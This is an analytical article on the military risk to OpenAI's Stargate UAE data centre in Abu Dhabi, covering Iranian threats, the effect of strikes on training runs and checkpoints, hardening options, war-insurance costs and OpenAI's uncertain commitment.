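The threat to Stargate UAE, the cluster that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, was retaliatory. In early April, Revolutionary Guards general Ebrahim Zolfaghari published a video threatening the site with "complete and utter annihilation" if Washington attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that the Guards had already named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets", including Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco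 and G42.

The campus is also near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), another Reuters story, published in The Straits Times. A missile meant for the base could hit the campus. Reuters had mentioned no hit on the campus as of September.

### What an attack does to a training run

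A bank's payment system runs on a handful of ordinary servers. If a drone destroys them and the bank has a backup, it can rent equivalent machines in Frankfurt the same day, because every large cloud region has some to spare.

A training run uses thousands of accelerators in sync, so the failure of one usually stops the rest. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. After each interruption, the software reloads the last checkpoint and continues. If a strike only cuts the power, the developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint, plus the time the power is out.

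This works only if the checkpoint survives. A checkpoint is larger than a finished model because it also holds running averages for every weight. At twelve bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model needs a 12-terabyte checkpoint. A ten-gigabit-per-second line can carry that abroad in under three hours, so a developer can send out several checkpoints a day. A developer that stored its checkpoints only in two Bahrain zones could have lost the entire run.

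The chips are harder to replace. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts could power roughly 100,000 Blackwells, which would cost about $7 billion at the per-chip price of ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster. If half survived a strike and still had power and cooling, the training run could resume on them at about half speed. If the strike destroyed a shared substation or cooling plant, none of the chips could operate.

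No cloud company keeps 100,000 connected accelerators idle for emergencies, so the developer would have to take them from other work or wait for new ones. The first 200 megawatts of the campus were still unfinished 17 months after its announcement. If rebuilding also took 17 months and the leading clusters kept growing 2.5-fold a year, an identical replacement would be only 27% as large, relative to the leading clusters, as the original had been.

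### Protection and its price

Reuters' sources, who included a US official and industry executives, said the UAE would probably spread the rest of the five-gigawatt campus over several sites and add protection to the first phase. Options included interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and underground halls. The most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, might go inside mountains. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

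Putting the chips underground would protect them but leave other equipment exposed. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre comes out as heat, so a 200-megawatt hall needs about 200 megawatts of cooling. The equipment that releases this heat has to be outdoors. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in November that protection must extend to substations, cable routes and undersea links, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026).

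Splitting the campus into smaller sites would limit the damage from one strike and could still allow training. Five gigawatts would supply 25 sites of 200 megawatts, each able to complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about three months. Splitting would be a bigger drawback for developers that want much larger runs.

Conventional security costs little compared with the chips. Consultants estimate that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million and that advanced security adds up to 5% of construction costs, according to EnterpriseAM. These measures stop intruders but not drones. An interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system costs around $4 million and an Iranian attack drone perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, but the first phase of Stargate UAE is worth about as much as 1,500 interceptors. The supply of interceptors is a tighter limit than their cost, because the UAE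 also needs them to defend its cities, airports and oil terminals.

Insurance is the largest recurring cost. Standard property, cyber and business-interruption policies exclude war, so a company has to buy separate cover, which many Gulf businesses had dropped to save money. A month into the war, insurers in the Gulf typically charged 6% to 8% of a building's value, up from far less than 1% before the war, according to an S&P analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*.

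Insuring Stargate UAE's first phase, about $6 billion of the cluster's $30 billion, would cost $360 million to $480 million a year if those are annual rates and apply to chips as well as buildings. Writing off that $6 billion over five years costs $1.2 billion a year, so war cover would add 30% to 40%. Rates have probably changed since, and a payout would not get the developer replacement chips any sooner.

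The effect of hardening on premiums may therefore matter more than the cost of the hardening. Each percentage point cut from the premium rate on the full $30 billion cluster would save $300 million a year, enough to pay for $1.5 billion of protection in five years.

### Projects since the war began

The war has not stopped construction in the Gulf. The Middle East has about one gigawatt of data-centre capacity, with another 2.2 under construction and 12 planned, according to figures from the property company JLL reported by EnterpriseAM. The capacity under construction is a better guide to what companies will do than the planned capacity, though many of them committed the money before March.

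Stargate UAE's first phase is running somewhat late. In June, Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), which reads like promotional material, gave the third quarter as the phase's completion date, but in late October it was still not quite finished. Delays of this length are common in construction even without a war.

OpenAI's commitment to the Abu Dhabi campus is less certain than the 2025 announcements suggested. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had not signed a lease there, though officials expected it to take 20% of the campus, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. A month earlier, OpenAI had leased another campus of 10 gigawatts, ten times the size of that share (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

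The war may not explain the missing lease, because OpenAI also gave up planned sites in Norway and Britain, which were not under attack, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. On 2 November it also announced a multi-year partnership with G42 and the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That deal covers the use of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI can supply from data centres anywhere.

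### Israel and Saudi Arabia

Israel and Saudi Arabia have said little in public about the UAE's access to chips. In 2020 Israel opposed the sale of F-35 fighter jets to the UAE, then dropped its objection after Washington promised to preserve Israel's military advantage. American law requires arms sales in the region to preserve that advantage, but AI chips are commercial goods under the Export Administration Regulations, so Israel has no comparable formal claim. It might still care, since the UAE's armed forces can now import advanced chips without a licence. For now, Israel and the UAE share an enemy in Iran, which has fired at both.

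Saudi Arabia has sought the same chips for its own company, Humain, and has received narrower access. The Gulf states are each building their own AI infrastructure, and Yasir Atalan of the CSIS Futures Lab told EnterpriseAM that they should treat it as a shared regional project. Sharing would help with an ordinary breakdown. But after the ceasefire collapsed in July, Iran attacked targets in Bahrain, Qatar, Kuwait, the UAE and Oman, so a Gulf neighbour may be a poor backup in a war.

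### How much risk a frontier cluster can bear

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is not the first region to expand computing while under attack, and pointed to Ukraine. Ukraine's experience is better evidence for keeping backups than for building frontier clusters in a war zone. It kept public services running partly by copying state data to cloud servers abroad, and no one was installing billions of dollars' worth of AI chips in the country.

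The insurance rate gives a rough idea of the danger. Suppose that 7% is the yearly chance of losing the site:

chance of loss during a 90-day run = 1 − 0.93^(90/365) ≈ 1.8%

chance of loss over five years = 1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 30%

The 7% is too high in that it includes the insurers' profit and a markup for wartime scarcity, but too low in that Iran has named this campus as a target, unlike the average office block.

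A developer that rents the site for one run and copies its checkpoints abroad might accept a 1.8% risk, but the company that owns the chips faces the 30% risk. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on who would own the chips at Stargate UAE, which the partners have not made clear.

War risk also comes in bursts, so an average understates it at some times and overstates it at others. The April 2026 ceasefire lasted about three months, the length of a large training run, so a developer that began training on the first day of the ceasefire would have been finishing as the fighting resumed.

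Amazon's losses are limited evidence of how a defended campus would fare, because commercial cloud buildings don't normally have their own air defences. The share of missiles and drones aimed at the Al Dhafra base that got through would be better evidence. If it was small, similar protection could make the campus next to the base insurable. Concrete and jamming are unlikely to be enough if it was large.

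The price of war cover in a quiet year would test the supporters' view that this is a manageable cost. A return to well under 1% would support it, while a rate that stayed at several per cent would mean that insurers expect more attacks. A signed lease from OpenAI would be weaker evidence, since cheap power or Emirati money could explain it. Training a flagship model in Abu Dhabi would be stronger evidence if OpenAI did so without holding a cluster of similar size in reserve elsewhere.
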